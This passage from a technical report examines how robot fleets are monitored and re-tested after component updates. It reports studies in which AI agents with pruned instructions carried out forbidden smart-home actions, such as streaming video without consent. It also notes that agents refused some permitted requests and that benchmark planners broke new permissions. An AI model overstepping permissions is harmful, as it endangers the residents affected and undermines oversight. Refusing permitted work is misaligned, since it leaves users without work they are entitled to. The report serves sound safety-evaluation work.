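score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

D₁ is the difference between the first and second groups of plans, D₂ the difference between the second and third, and so on. The running total lets Sentinel detect both slight jitter that continues throughout a task and a few large changes of plan. Sentinel raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Agia set this threshold so that 95% of the policy's earlier successful runs had stayed below it.

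A robot can also fail without moving erratically, by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends video of the attempt to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model also receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. One such model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to reply. That delay may be acceptable when a robot has stalled, but it is too long to prevent a collision.

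In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, Agia used 10 successful and 10 failed attempts:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic movement | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Stalled progress | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The detectors complemented each other in simulation too. When robots failed mainly by making no progress, the movement detector found 44% of the failures. Adding the video detector raised this to 93%, while the false-alarm rate increased by 7%. Using video rather than a single image mattered a great deal, since GPT-4o judged every attempt at a simulated box-closing task a failure when it had only one image.

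One result supports judging robots by behaviour rather than by novelty. Agia changed the size of the box so that the robots faced situations outside their training, and they still succeeded in 41% of attempts. Detectors that looked for unfamiliar images raised a false alarm on all of those successes. The best version of a detector that monitored the robots' movements raised a false alarm on only 7% of them, while still catching 99% of the failures. Unfamiliar conditions made failure more likely, but they did not reliably predict which attempts would fail.

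This evidence applies only indirectly to a fleet with changing components. Agia varied the size and position of objects, not the robot's gripper, controller or firmware. The study first appeared in 2024, and a newer vision-language model might judge the videos better or faster. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, and that it may miss some. In the chair test, its warning came an average of 9.6 seconds into the attempt, so a robot working near people would still need a safety layer to stop it in time.

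### From an alarm to a re-evaluation

An alarm should make the robot pause or call for help, but a single alarm doesn't justify re-evaluating every robot with the same fingerprint. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of normal tasks, a robot that does 200 tasks a day will have about 10 false alarms a day, and a fleet of 500 will have about 5,000. To decide whether to re-evaluate, the operator needs to look for a change in the alarm rate.

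Suppose 12 robots have the fingerprint c19d…8b and carry out 2,400 tasks in a day. The operator would expect about 120 false alarms, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 100 or more than 140. If the robots raised 180 alarms, the server could open a review for that fingerprint, stop sending the configuration to more robots and restrict those already running it. Engineers would then repeat the tests most relevant to the alarms. In practice, the normal range would be wider because alarms tend to cluster when a site is busy or receives an unusual delivery.

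Reducing false alarms requires more data. If a new run happens under the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 10 earlier runs, as in the chair experiment, the chance that a new run scores higher than all of them is 1 in 11. To cut false alarms to 1 in 1,000 in this way, engineers would need at least 999 successful runs. A higher threshold would also let more real failures pass.

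The operator can also count how often the safety layer intervenes. Suppose the layer cuts the arm's speed 40 times an hour under a new policy, compared with 4 times under the old one. The layer may have prevented any harm, but safety now depends on it more often. Engineers should find out why before a sensor fault or a missed detection keeps the layer from slowing the arm when it should.

### Why a new model may need a new threshold

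Sentinel's threshold comes from successful runs of the policy it monitors, so it may not suit a different policy. Suppose 95% of policy 4's successful runs score below 8, and the operator sets the threshold there. If policy 5 varies its plans more and its successful runs score about 12, it will set off an alarm on almost every task. If policy 5 is instead smoother and its successful runs score below 3, the danger is greater, because it could become more than twice as erratic as usual without setting off an alarm.

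The operator therefore has to collect successful runs of each new policy before relying on the monitor. People have to supervise those runs, which brings back some of the testing that monitoring was supposed to replace. A new camera or gripper may also affect the monitor's scores, because the policy plans its movements partly from camera images.

The video detector can also change, and may judge the same robot differently if a supplier updates the cloud-hosted vision-language model. The operator should record the detector's model, prompt and threshold in the manifest. After a change, the operator could replay saved videos of known successes and failures to check whether the detector still classifies them correctly.

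*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes another research system, Sirius-Fleet, which refits its monitor whenever the policy changes. The monitor calls a person when it predicts trouble. One part of it learns from the moments just before people took control in the past, and another measures how unfamiliar the current scene is. In the first round of work, people supervised the robots all the time because the researchers had no data to train these predictors. After each round, the researchers used the new recordings to update both the policy and the monitor.

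Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated tasks and 10 real ones. Over three rounds, the policy's success rate without human help increased by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. With people stepping in when the monitor alerted them, the overall success rate stayed above 95%. The tests used five human operators, one type of arm and slow tasks in which a person could easily correct a mistake. The results show that a monitor can reduce the supervision needed in those conditions, but not that it could protect someone from a fast-moving arm.

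Sirius-Fleet also becomes more tolerant of unfamiliar scenes in tasks where people intervene less often. This makes sense if the policy has improved. But people may also intervene less because they are tired or trust the robot too much, and the monitor would then become more tolerant even if the policy had not improved. An operator could guard against this by having someone else review a random sample of the recordings in which nobody intervened.

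### Staged rollouts and rare harms

In a staged rollout, an operator sends an update to a few robots and widens the release only if they perform well, which limits how many robots a bad update can affect. The operator may first use shadow running, in which the new version produces outputs without moving the robot. The operator then chooses the size and length of each stage, the measurements that would stop the release, and the version to restore.

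The operator still needs the component list to choose the first robots for a trial. The warehouse fleet's fifth policy version can appear in 30 configurations, so a trial on five robots can cover at most five of them.

Small trials can reveal common problems quickly. Five robots doing 200 tasks a day complete 7,000 tasks in a week. If the old policy drops one crate in 200, the operator would expect about 35 drops, while a policy that drops twice as many would cause about 70. Rare harms are much harder to see. Suppose a new policy causes a serious injury once in every 100,000 hours of work, and each robot works 20 hours a day. The chance of at least one injury during a stage is

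chance = 1 − e^(−hours / 100,000)

| Stage | Robot-hours | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 robots for 1 week | 700 | 0.7% |
| 50 robots for 2 weeks | 14,000 | 13% |
| 500 robots for 4 weeks | 280,000 | 94% |

The operator would probably complete both trial stages without an injury and release the policy to the whole fleet, where an injury would be likely within a month. Restoring the old version after that injury would protect other people but not the person already hurt.

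Automatic rollback can also miss faults that are not rare. In a separate simulation, Qin and colleagues deliberately damaged new versions of a robot's learned modules and released them. Their software restored the previous version if the robot's reward, a measure of task performance, fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught 9 of 12 damaged versions and never reversed a healthy one. All three misses were in the same training run, where the performance drops were too small to trigger the rule. The researchers also tested a check before release, which stopped all 12. A rule like theirs won't respond to losses below its threshold, or to a policy that finishes its tasks as well as before but passes closer to people.

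Near misses are more common than injuries, so operators can use them as an earlier warning. They might halt a rollout if the usual margin between robots and people shrinks, or if the safety layer makes more emergency stops. This works only for dangers that the robot detects. If a person detector misses someone crouching beside a shelf, the log will contain no near miss, because the software calculates distances only to the people it has found. Cameras in the building could reveal such cases, provided they don't use the same detector.

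## Whether tests of the parts hold for the combination

How much engineers must re-evaluate after a change depends on what a test of one component shows about the whole robot. If a gripper that passed with policy 4 will also work with policy 5, engineers can reuse most old results and focus on the few changes that matter. If results often fail to carry over, engineers have to test the combinations or rely on a safety layer to contain undetected faults. Recent experiments, most of them in simulation, show that a policy's success rate can fall sharply when something around it changes, though the size of the drop varies widely by policy and kind of change.

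### Assumptions that components make about each other

Two components can each pass their tests and fail together because one relies on something the other doesn't provide. The earlier mix-up between centimetres and millimetres is the simplest case. Timing can cause a similar fault. Suppose developers trained a policy on camera images that were 50 milliseconds old, and a new image processor delivers them 150 milliseconds old. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, it will be 10 cm further along than the policy was trained to allow for. The processor may still have passed its own tests if they measured only how accurately it recognised crates.

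Each component can also rely on the other to make a check. Suppose planner 2 checks that a shelf is empty before it sends the robot to put a crate there, so policy 4 doesn't check. The developers of planner 3 left the check out because they tested it with policy 5, which does check. Both pairs work, but if planner 3 runs with policy 4, neither checks the shelf, and the robot may push a crate into one that is already there.

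A planner can also hide a weakness in the component below it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a planner breaks instructions into steps, so that unusual wording never reaches the component that controls the arm. Tests of the whole system would show that it handles unusual wording well, but not what the arm would do after an operator installed a planner that passed on the original words.

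An interface check, such as the comparison of requirements in *Nautilus*, can catch a mismatch only if developers have declared the relevant facts, and some faults don't involve any fact they could declare.

| Possible mismatch | What an interface check can compare | What only a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The units each component declares | Whether the declaration is correct |
| Timing | The delay the policy allows for and the processor's usual delay | How the robot copes with an occasional longer delay |
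| Shared checks | The conditions each component requires and guarantees | Whether the check works |
| Camera position | The measured position and the positions in the training data | How well the policy works from there |
| Controller settings | The current settings and those used in training | How hard the robot pushes |
| A policy that ignores its instructions | Nothing | Whether the robot picks up the right object |

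### Moving the camera or the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate, then repeated the tasks with one thing changed. One policy, π0, completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but only 15.8% after the researchers moved the camera and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. It still completed 79.6% under new lighting.

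Some of these changes were far larger than a repair would cause. The researchers placed the camera up to twice as far away or up to 75 degrees around the scene. In other tests they turned it by only 2 to 10 degrees. The averages combine all of these tests, so they don't show what would happen if a technician refitted a camera a few millimetres out of place.

Later papers report better results on the same benchmark. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) argues that camera and pose changes do the most harm when a policy expresses movements in fixed coordinates, because the numbers describing the same reach then change greatly. Its policy uses coordinates that depend on what the robot currently observes. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy with no extra training for the changed conditions, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a new training method. The table compares their success rates with those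 of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies in the 2025 tests.

| Source | Camera moved | Different start pose |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues (OpenVLA-OFT) | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 96.2% |

None of these policies does well on both changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* rarely fails when the start pose changes, but it still fails about four times in ten when the camera moves. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that its policy fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, and that this was the only kind of change on which it failed. An operator that knows only a policy's average score therefore can't tell which repairs will make it perform worse.

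*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that the benchmark behind the camera figures moves the camera watching the scene but not the one on the robot's wrist. A policy can still use the wrist view, which seems to help a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera completed only 10.4% of the tasks with a moved scene camera. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform with a new gripper that blocks or shifts the wrist view.

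Training can make a policy less sensitive to a particular change. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further examples, which included new camera positions but not new start poses. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different start pose. Many of the new camera positions were within about 5 degrees of those in the test, so the result shows that the policy tolerates views close to ones it has seen. An operator could ask the supplier which camera positions the training data covered, and treat a recalibration outside that range as a new combination.

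### Changing the gripper, controller or planner

None of these experiments fitted a different gripper to a robot that already had a trained policy. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) provides indirect evidence by erasing a simulated robot from its own camera images while leaving the rest of the scene visible. Across eight comparisons, with 150 attempts under each condition, success rates fell from 94–99% to 5–73%. The policies evidently use the sight of the robot to guide its movements. A new gripper changes the robot's appearance much less than erasing the robot does, so replacing the gripper could have a far smaller effect.

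A robot arm's stiffness can depend on its policy as well as its controller's gains, which set how hard the motors push when the arm is away from its target. *Tune to Learn* (2026) trained one policy to behave stiffly with a soft controller and another to behave softly with a stiff one. In tests that measured how far the arm moved when pushed at its end, the arm was about five times stiffer with the softer controller, although its motors had 32 times less stiffness, because the policy had learned to compensate.

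The experiment did not swap controllers after training, but a simple calculation shows why a swap could be dangerous. A controller pushes with roughly this force:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position)

Suppose a policy has learned to press on a box by setting a target position 10 cm inside it. With a controller stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. With a controller 32 times stiffer, the same target produces 320 newtons. The policy might correct itself after a moment, and a working force limit would prevent harm, but tests of the controller alone would not reveal the risk.

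The evidence on base models, the general vision-language models from which developers build policies, is weaker still. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares systems that differ in robustness and attributes the difference to how the base model's output reaches the policy, rather than to the base model itself. If that is right, developers could infer little about a robot from good results for its new base model. The researchers did not test this by replacing the base model in a finished system.

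A new planner can expose a fault that was already in the policy. Fei and colleagues rewrote instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the attempts they examined, the robot picked up the original object. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. A warehouse policy with this fault would pass every test if the old planner always requested the crate at the front, but would fetch the wrong crate when a new planner requested one further back.

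### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each condition. If two changes act independently, and the policy almost always succeeds without them, multiplying the two separate success rates should give the rate for the pair. These are four of the fifteen pairs:

| Changes | Success with each alone | Expected together | Measured together |
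|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3%, 85.8% | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| Background and image noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 61.3% | 51.1% |
| Camera and start pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| Lighting and object layout | 82.1%, 71.8% | 58.9% | 57.2% |

All fifteen pairs did worse than expected, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. The researchers found a statistical interaction in twelve of them. They conclude that a policy's ability to cope with new conditions can't be broken down into separate parts.

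That conclusion seems too strong. The separate tests consistently overestimated success, but they were still useful because the pairs with the lowest expected success nearly always did worst. An engineer could use them to decide which combinations to try first. The error is still too large to approve a combination for use near people, because an 11-point drop in success could include many new collisions or dropped objects. The experiment also covers only one policy, and the researchers changed its surroundings and starting pose rather than installing new software or hardware.

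### Covering every pair in the warehouse fleet

Pairwise testing is a compromise between testing components separately and testing every configuration. Engineers choose a set of configurations in which every version of each component appears at least once with every version of each other component. The warehouse fleet, before its fifth policy, had three planners, four policies, two controllers and five camera-and-gripper revisions. These form 71 pairs:

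12 (planner and policy) + 6 (planner and controller) + 15 (planner and gripper) + 8 (policy and controller) + 20 (policy and gripper) + 10 (controller and gripper) = 71

Each configuration contains six pairs, only one of which joins a policy and a gripper. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, so the engineers need at least 20 configurations. The following plan shows that 20 are enough, compared with 120 for full testing. Each cell gives the planner and then the controller to use with that policy and gripper.

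| | Gripper 1 | Gripper 2 | Gripper 3 | Gripper 4 | Gripper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Policy 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Policy 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Policy 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Every row and every column contains all three planners and both controllers, and all six planner-controller combinations appear somewhere. When the company releases policy 5, it can cover the new pairs by testing one new row of five configurations instead of all 30 that the policy makes possible.

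A failure in this plan doesn't immediately show which components caused it. If policy 3 fails with gripper 5, the problem could also involve planner 1 or controller 1. The engineers would have to repeat the test with one component changed at a time.

The plan's 20 configurations also cover only 80 of the fleet's 154 possible groups of three component versions. Covering all 154 would take 60 configurations, half of all possible configurations. The 20-configuration plan would miss the earlier combination of a fast policy, a late-braking controller and a heavy gripper if those three versions never appeared together.

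The case for accepting that risk comes from conventional software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied past failures in systems such as web browsers, servers and medical devices. They found that one or two factors triggered most failures, and none involved more than six. If robot failures follow the same pattern, testing pairs would find most faults with a sixth of the effort.

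Learned components may not follow this pattern closely. A conventional fault usually appears whenever its triggering conditions are present, so one test of the right pair will reveal it. A learned policy may instead succeed slightly less often with one gripper than with another, and a single successful attempt would prove very little. Each of the 20 configurations would need repeated trials, and more of them if the fault is rare. Policy versions also differ in many ways at once, unlike a software setting that is either on or off.

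The simulated tests fit part of the pattern, since single changes caused large drops and a second change made the drops larger. The tests included no groups of three components, so we can't tell from them how often a third component matters. Pairwise testing looks like a reasonable minimum for the fleet, provided engineers also test any groups of three they have a physical reason to worry about, such as those that affect braking.

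### Safeguards that ordinary tasks never use

Even testing all 120 configurations could miss a lost safeguard if no test included the situation the safeguard was for. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied this problem in AI agents that control smart-home devices. Such an agent works from a "skill", a set of written instructions. Some of these instructions are practical tips about operating a device, while others are rules about permission, such as requiring everyone in the home to agree before the agent streams video from a shared room.

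After upgrading to a more capable model, developers may delete instructions that it no longer seems to need, then check that the agent can still do its permitted tasks. If a deleted rule permits every request in the tests, the agent can produce identical results with or without the rule, even if it would behave differently on requests the rule forbids.

The same applies to a robot planner whose prompt forbids lifting a crate over a person. If nobody stands near the route during the tests, deleting that rule won't change the results.

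Zhan and colleagues tried this with 12 skills and four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. For each skill and model, a program deleted every instruction it could without reducing success on permitted tasks by more than a set margin. It removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the instructions, and 31 of the 48 shortened skills were empty.

The researchers then gave the agents matched sets of four requests for the same action. One request was permitted, and each of the other three changed one fact that made the action forbidden. In a forbidden request to stream video, a resident had withdrawn consent six days earlier. In another set, the agent was told to raise a water heater to 58 °C without the second approval that protected people from scalding. The researchers tested each version of the instructions on 432 forbidden requests.

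| Version | Forbidden actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 38 (9%) |
| Shortened instructions | 265 (61%) |
| Shortened, with the permission rules put back | 29 (7%) |
| Shortened, with separate software checking each action | 0 |

The separate check works like a robot's safety layer. With it, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 27 of 36 permitted requests, compared with 34 under the full instructions. The check blocked none of the requests the model didn't complete, and in most cases the model had refused to act. When the researchers combined the check with a prompt about the model's responsibilities, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31 requests. All four models then met the standards for both safety and usefulness, though GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed with one more refusal.

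With a stricter version of the check, two components that were each sound failed together. When the models were asked to export a week of records about who was at home, they sometimes filled in an optional field with "7 days". The tool accepted that field, but the permission matched only one exact form of the request, so the check wrongly rejected eight exports.

Model upgrades motivated the experiment, but it supports a narrower claim because the researchers used the same models before and after shortening the skills. They chose a deletion method that would show how much could be deleted without failing ordinary tests, and a careful developer would probably have kept an obvious rule about consent. The devices were also simulated, except in a check with one real camera. But ordinary tests can miss a deleted rule whatever these details are. A fleet operator that installs a new planner should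 repeat a few tasks with only the dangerous fact changed, for example by putting a dummy under the crate's normal route.

### Upgrades in the middle of a task

The robot benchmark *EmbodiedGovBench* reports measured results for upgrades as well as a test design. In 25 simulated household tasks, one of a robot's capabilities changed version, lost a permission or became obsolete while the robot was working. The researchers compared four planners: one chose actions partly by how feasible they seemed, one pursued only task success, one wrote its own control code, and one had extra checks for versions and permissions.

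| Planner | Upgrades noticed | Broke the new permissions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility scores | 68% | 28% | 100% |
| Task success only | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Writes its own code | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Version and permission checks | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The planner with the checks would have ranked last on completed tasks alone, but it was the only one that detected every upgrade and followed the new permissions. It scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans after an upgrade, while the others scored zero.

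The ranking is unsurprising because the researchers gave the fourth planner the functions that the benchmark measures. Two of the other planners were simplified imitations of published systems. The simulated upgrades changed version labels and permissions but left the model's weights alone, so they tested whether a planner detects a change and couldn't show whether a new policy moves the robot differently. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a good score predicts fewer problems in real use.

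The benchmark belongs to a series of seven papers by one group on building, upgrading and testing robot software. Its five authors also wrote *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, and two of them, Qin and Luan, led the experiment in which a badly placed forbidden zone stopped a robot arm. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

*EmbodiedGovBench* provides only a protocol for fleets with mixed versions. The researchers did not run those tasks, because doing so would have required a simulator that coordinates several robots.

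## How much testing a flagged combination needs

Each of the 20 configurations in the warehouse fleet's pairwise plan needs repeated trials. The number of trials depends mostly on how rare a failure the operator wants to rule out, and it determines whether re-evaluation can keep pace with updates. An operator can repeat a day of tests after every release and keep untested combinations off the floor. If the tests take a year, the operator has to sort changes by their likely effect or rely on a safety layer.

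### Trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails at a task with probability *p*, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the operator needs enough successes that a robot with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

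For small values of *p*, the answer is close to 3 divided by *p*. The table assumes two minutes per trial.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials without a failure | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 10 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 9,986 |

Robotics researchers typically run between 10 and 60 trials of a policy in each setting. Even if all 60 trials succeed, that is only evidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

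If a failure occurs, the operator can fix the fault and start again, or follow a plan that allows one failure, which needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. Good configurations will sometimes need this allowance, because even a robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

### The cost for the warehouse fleet

Testing all 120 configurations to the 1% standard would take 299 × 120 = 35,880 trials, or about 1,196 robot-hours. Testing only the 20 configurations in the pairwise plan would take 5,980 trials, or about 199 robot-hours. These figures exclude the time people spend putting crates back and checking results.

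The smaller set leaves 100 configurations untested. The operator can claim a failure rate below 1% for each of the 20 it tested, but extending that claim to the other 100 means assuming that no harmful fault needs three or more particular components. If the operator pools the results, 5,980 successes in a row support a claim that the average failure rate across the 20 is below about 0.05%, but one of them could still fail 1% of the time.

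A single update takes less testing. Policy 5 adds 30 configurations. Testing all of them would take 299 hours, while testing only the five that cover its new pairs would take about 50. If the company has four test robots working 20 hours a day, it could finish the full set in four days and the smaller one in less than a day. At this standard, re-evaluation could keep pace with weekly releases.

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable if the robot only has to repeat a lift, but not if it hits a person. The fleet performs 100,000 tasks a day, so 1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one a day, and proving that rate for all 30 new configurations would take the four test robots about ten years.

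Engineers can avoid most of these trials by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose someone steps in front of the arm once in every 1,000 lifts. If the robot fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases, the failure rate across all lifts is below 1 in 100,000. Testers could support that claim with 299 staged trials using a dummy instead of 299,572 ordinary lifts. This approach depends on knowing how often people step in front of the arm, and on the dummy triggering the robot's sensors as a person would.

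### Telling a good version from a slightly worse one

An operator may only want to know whether an update has made the robot worse. That can take more trials than the 1% claim, because both versions sometimes fail and chance affects both results. The usual formula for the number of trials per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For success rates of 90% and 85%, the formula gives

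n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Testing both versions would take about 1,360 trials, or 45 robot-hours, for one configuration. If the success rate had fallen to 80% instead, about 200 trials per version would be enough. Small drops in success rate therefore take many trials to detect, and a company that tests each update 30 times will miss most of them.

### A release check in simulation

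Qin and colleagues tested a short check in an experiment with deliberately damaged updates. They trained simulated robots to use two arms to put a peg in a hole, and repeated the training with four random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. In each run of 13 updates, they damaged three by adding random noise to the weights.

Before releasing an update, the researchers' software ran 30 new attempts with it and 30 with the current version. It released the update only if the average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. This promotion gate stopped all 12 damaged updates, but the researchers say they almost guaranteed that result by choosing noise strong enough to put the updates well past the threshold. The damaged versions lost 16% to 36% of their reward, so the experiment shows little about losses near 10%.

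The gate also rejected 22.5% of the updates that the researchers hadn't damaged. The rate was zero for two of the seeds, and 40% and 50% for the other two. Ordinary training can make a policy worse, so some of these rejections may have been correct, but the researchers didn't check which ones. An operator with a similar gate should expect to hold back some good updates, including ones that fix a fault.

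Without the gate, the damaged updates reduced the reward by an average of 14.5%. The rollback rule described earlier caught nine of the twelve after release. A later test used milder damage, which reduced the reward by up to about 13% on average. The rollback rule caught none of these updates because the losses stayed below its threshold. The gate also lets small losses add up, since it compares each update only with the version it would replace. Five losses of 9% in a row would leave the robot with 62% of its original reward.

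Test results for one trained policy are weak evidence about the next. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues trained the same system with three random seeds and recorded each run's best success rate over 20 rounds of training. The best rates were 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%, although only the random choices differed. A supplier that retrains a policy with an approved procedure may therefore produce a much worse one. Reporting only the best round also overstates a policy's success rate. If the true rate stayed at 50%, the best of 20 rounds with 30 attempts each would be about 67% by chance.

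### Stopping a test early

Rerunning a failed check gives a bad update another chance to pass. If a bad update has a 10% chance of passing once, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Adding trials to an inconclusive test and recalculating causes the same problem. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results, so engineers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

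Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test called N-SCORE. The engineer runs both policies, scores each attempt from 0 to 1, and updates a running total that starts at 1:

new total = old total × [1 + k × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The engineer stops the test and concludes that the new policy is better when the total reaches 20. The factor *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes the total, and the engineer must choose it before seeing that result. If *k* is 0.5, the total grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. Eight such results in a row raise it from 1 to 25.6, which is enough to end the test. If the new policy is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineer checks it.

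How many fewer trials are needed depends on the difference between the policies' success rates. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed an earlier test, STEP, for results scored only as success or failure, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. They compared two versions of a towel-folding policy from the same training run, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of attempts. STEP needed about 20 trials per version instead of the 50 they had run. It had not reached a decision after 100 trials per policy on another task, where the differences were 8 and 9 percentage points.

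Scoring trials in more detail can reduce the number needed. The 2026 study reanalysed five tasks on real robots, with 50 trials per policy for each task. Stopping early saved 16% to 25% of the trials when the researchers counted only success or failure, and about 45% when they gave partial credit for completed steps. For two of the five tasks, they could reach a decision only with partial credit. For a safety review, an operator could instead score how far the robot stayed from people.

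Both tests require independent trials under the same mix of conditions. If a gripper wears out during the test, or the technician does all the easy crates first, the 5% limit no longer holds. The limit also applies to each comparison separately, so across 30 configurations the operator could expect up to one or two false results unless it sets a stricter limit for each.

These tests check whether an update is better, but a fleet operator usually wants to know that it isn't worse. Adding a small permitted loss, such as 0.02, to the difference in the N-SCORE formula would test for that. A smaller permitted loss requires more trials.

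Early stopping helps less when testers need to show that the failure rate is below 1%. They can quickly reject a configuration that fails 5% of the time, because it will first fail after about 20 trials on average, but a good configuration still has to complete all 299 trials.

### Simulated trials with a correction

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may make a task easier or harder than it really is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot:

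estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose 700 simulated lifts give an average score of 0.90, and in 60 paired trials the real robot scores an average of 0.06 less than the simulated one. The estimate of the real robot's score is then 0.84. The extra simulations are useful if the simulator is wrong by a similar amount each time, because the correction is then precise. If its errors vary widely, the correction is as uncertain as an estimate from the 60 real trials alone.

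The test used a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It measured how closely the real and simulated scores rose and fell together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Policy and test | Agreement between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
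| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows used the same policy and simulator. The simulator correctly showed that the fourth starting position was harder, but when the researchers left that position out, it could no longer predict which of the remaining attempts would go well. An operator therefore can't assume that a simulator that worked for one set of tests will work for another.

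The remaining error is also large for a safety decision. In the best of the three cases, with 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the range of plausible average scores was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 for the real trials alone. That is much too wide to distinguish a score of 90% from one of 85%. More simulations wouldn't narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 real trials used for the correction.

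The method is valid only if the test conditions are a random sample of those the operator cares about and the engineers choose the paired trials at random from that sample. If they ran the real trials only on easy crates, the correction would be wrong for difficult ones. The size of the error also varies with the policy, so a flagged combination needs new paired trials, and the operator can't reuse the correction from the previous version.

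### World models

Building a conventional simulator takes time. The one in the experiment above required 3D models of the objects, a scan of the room and careful adjustment of the lighting. A world model is a learned alternative that uses a camera image and the robot's actions to generate video of what would happen next. A policy can practise inside the generated video, and another model judges whether it succeeded.

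World models are good at ranking policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports rankings of eight policies that closely matched those from real robots, using 100 hours of computing on one type of NVIDIA processor. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six policies over 90 sessions had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. In that test, however, the world model received each policy's actions as a fixed sequence, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a policy reacted to mistakes in the generated video.

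A world model can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. If it added 10 percentage points to every policy's rate, its results would correlate perfectly with the real rates, but a policy that succeeded 85% of the time would appear to succeed 95% of the time. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore sets a broader standard, under which a world model should preserve the ranking, the success rates and the risks seen in real trials. For a flagged configuration, the success rates and risks matter more than the ranking, because the operator needs to know whether this robot is safe enough, not only whether it is better than another.

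World models often overestimate how well a robot will perform. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model reproduced arm movements well and ranked policies correctly, but had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, though the comparison used only five real attempts for each task and policy. The older models in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had missed the object.

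*DreamTrue* introduces a model that reduces the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still larger than the difference between 90% and 85%. The researchers measured the error against a conventional simulator, so it could be larger against real robots.

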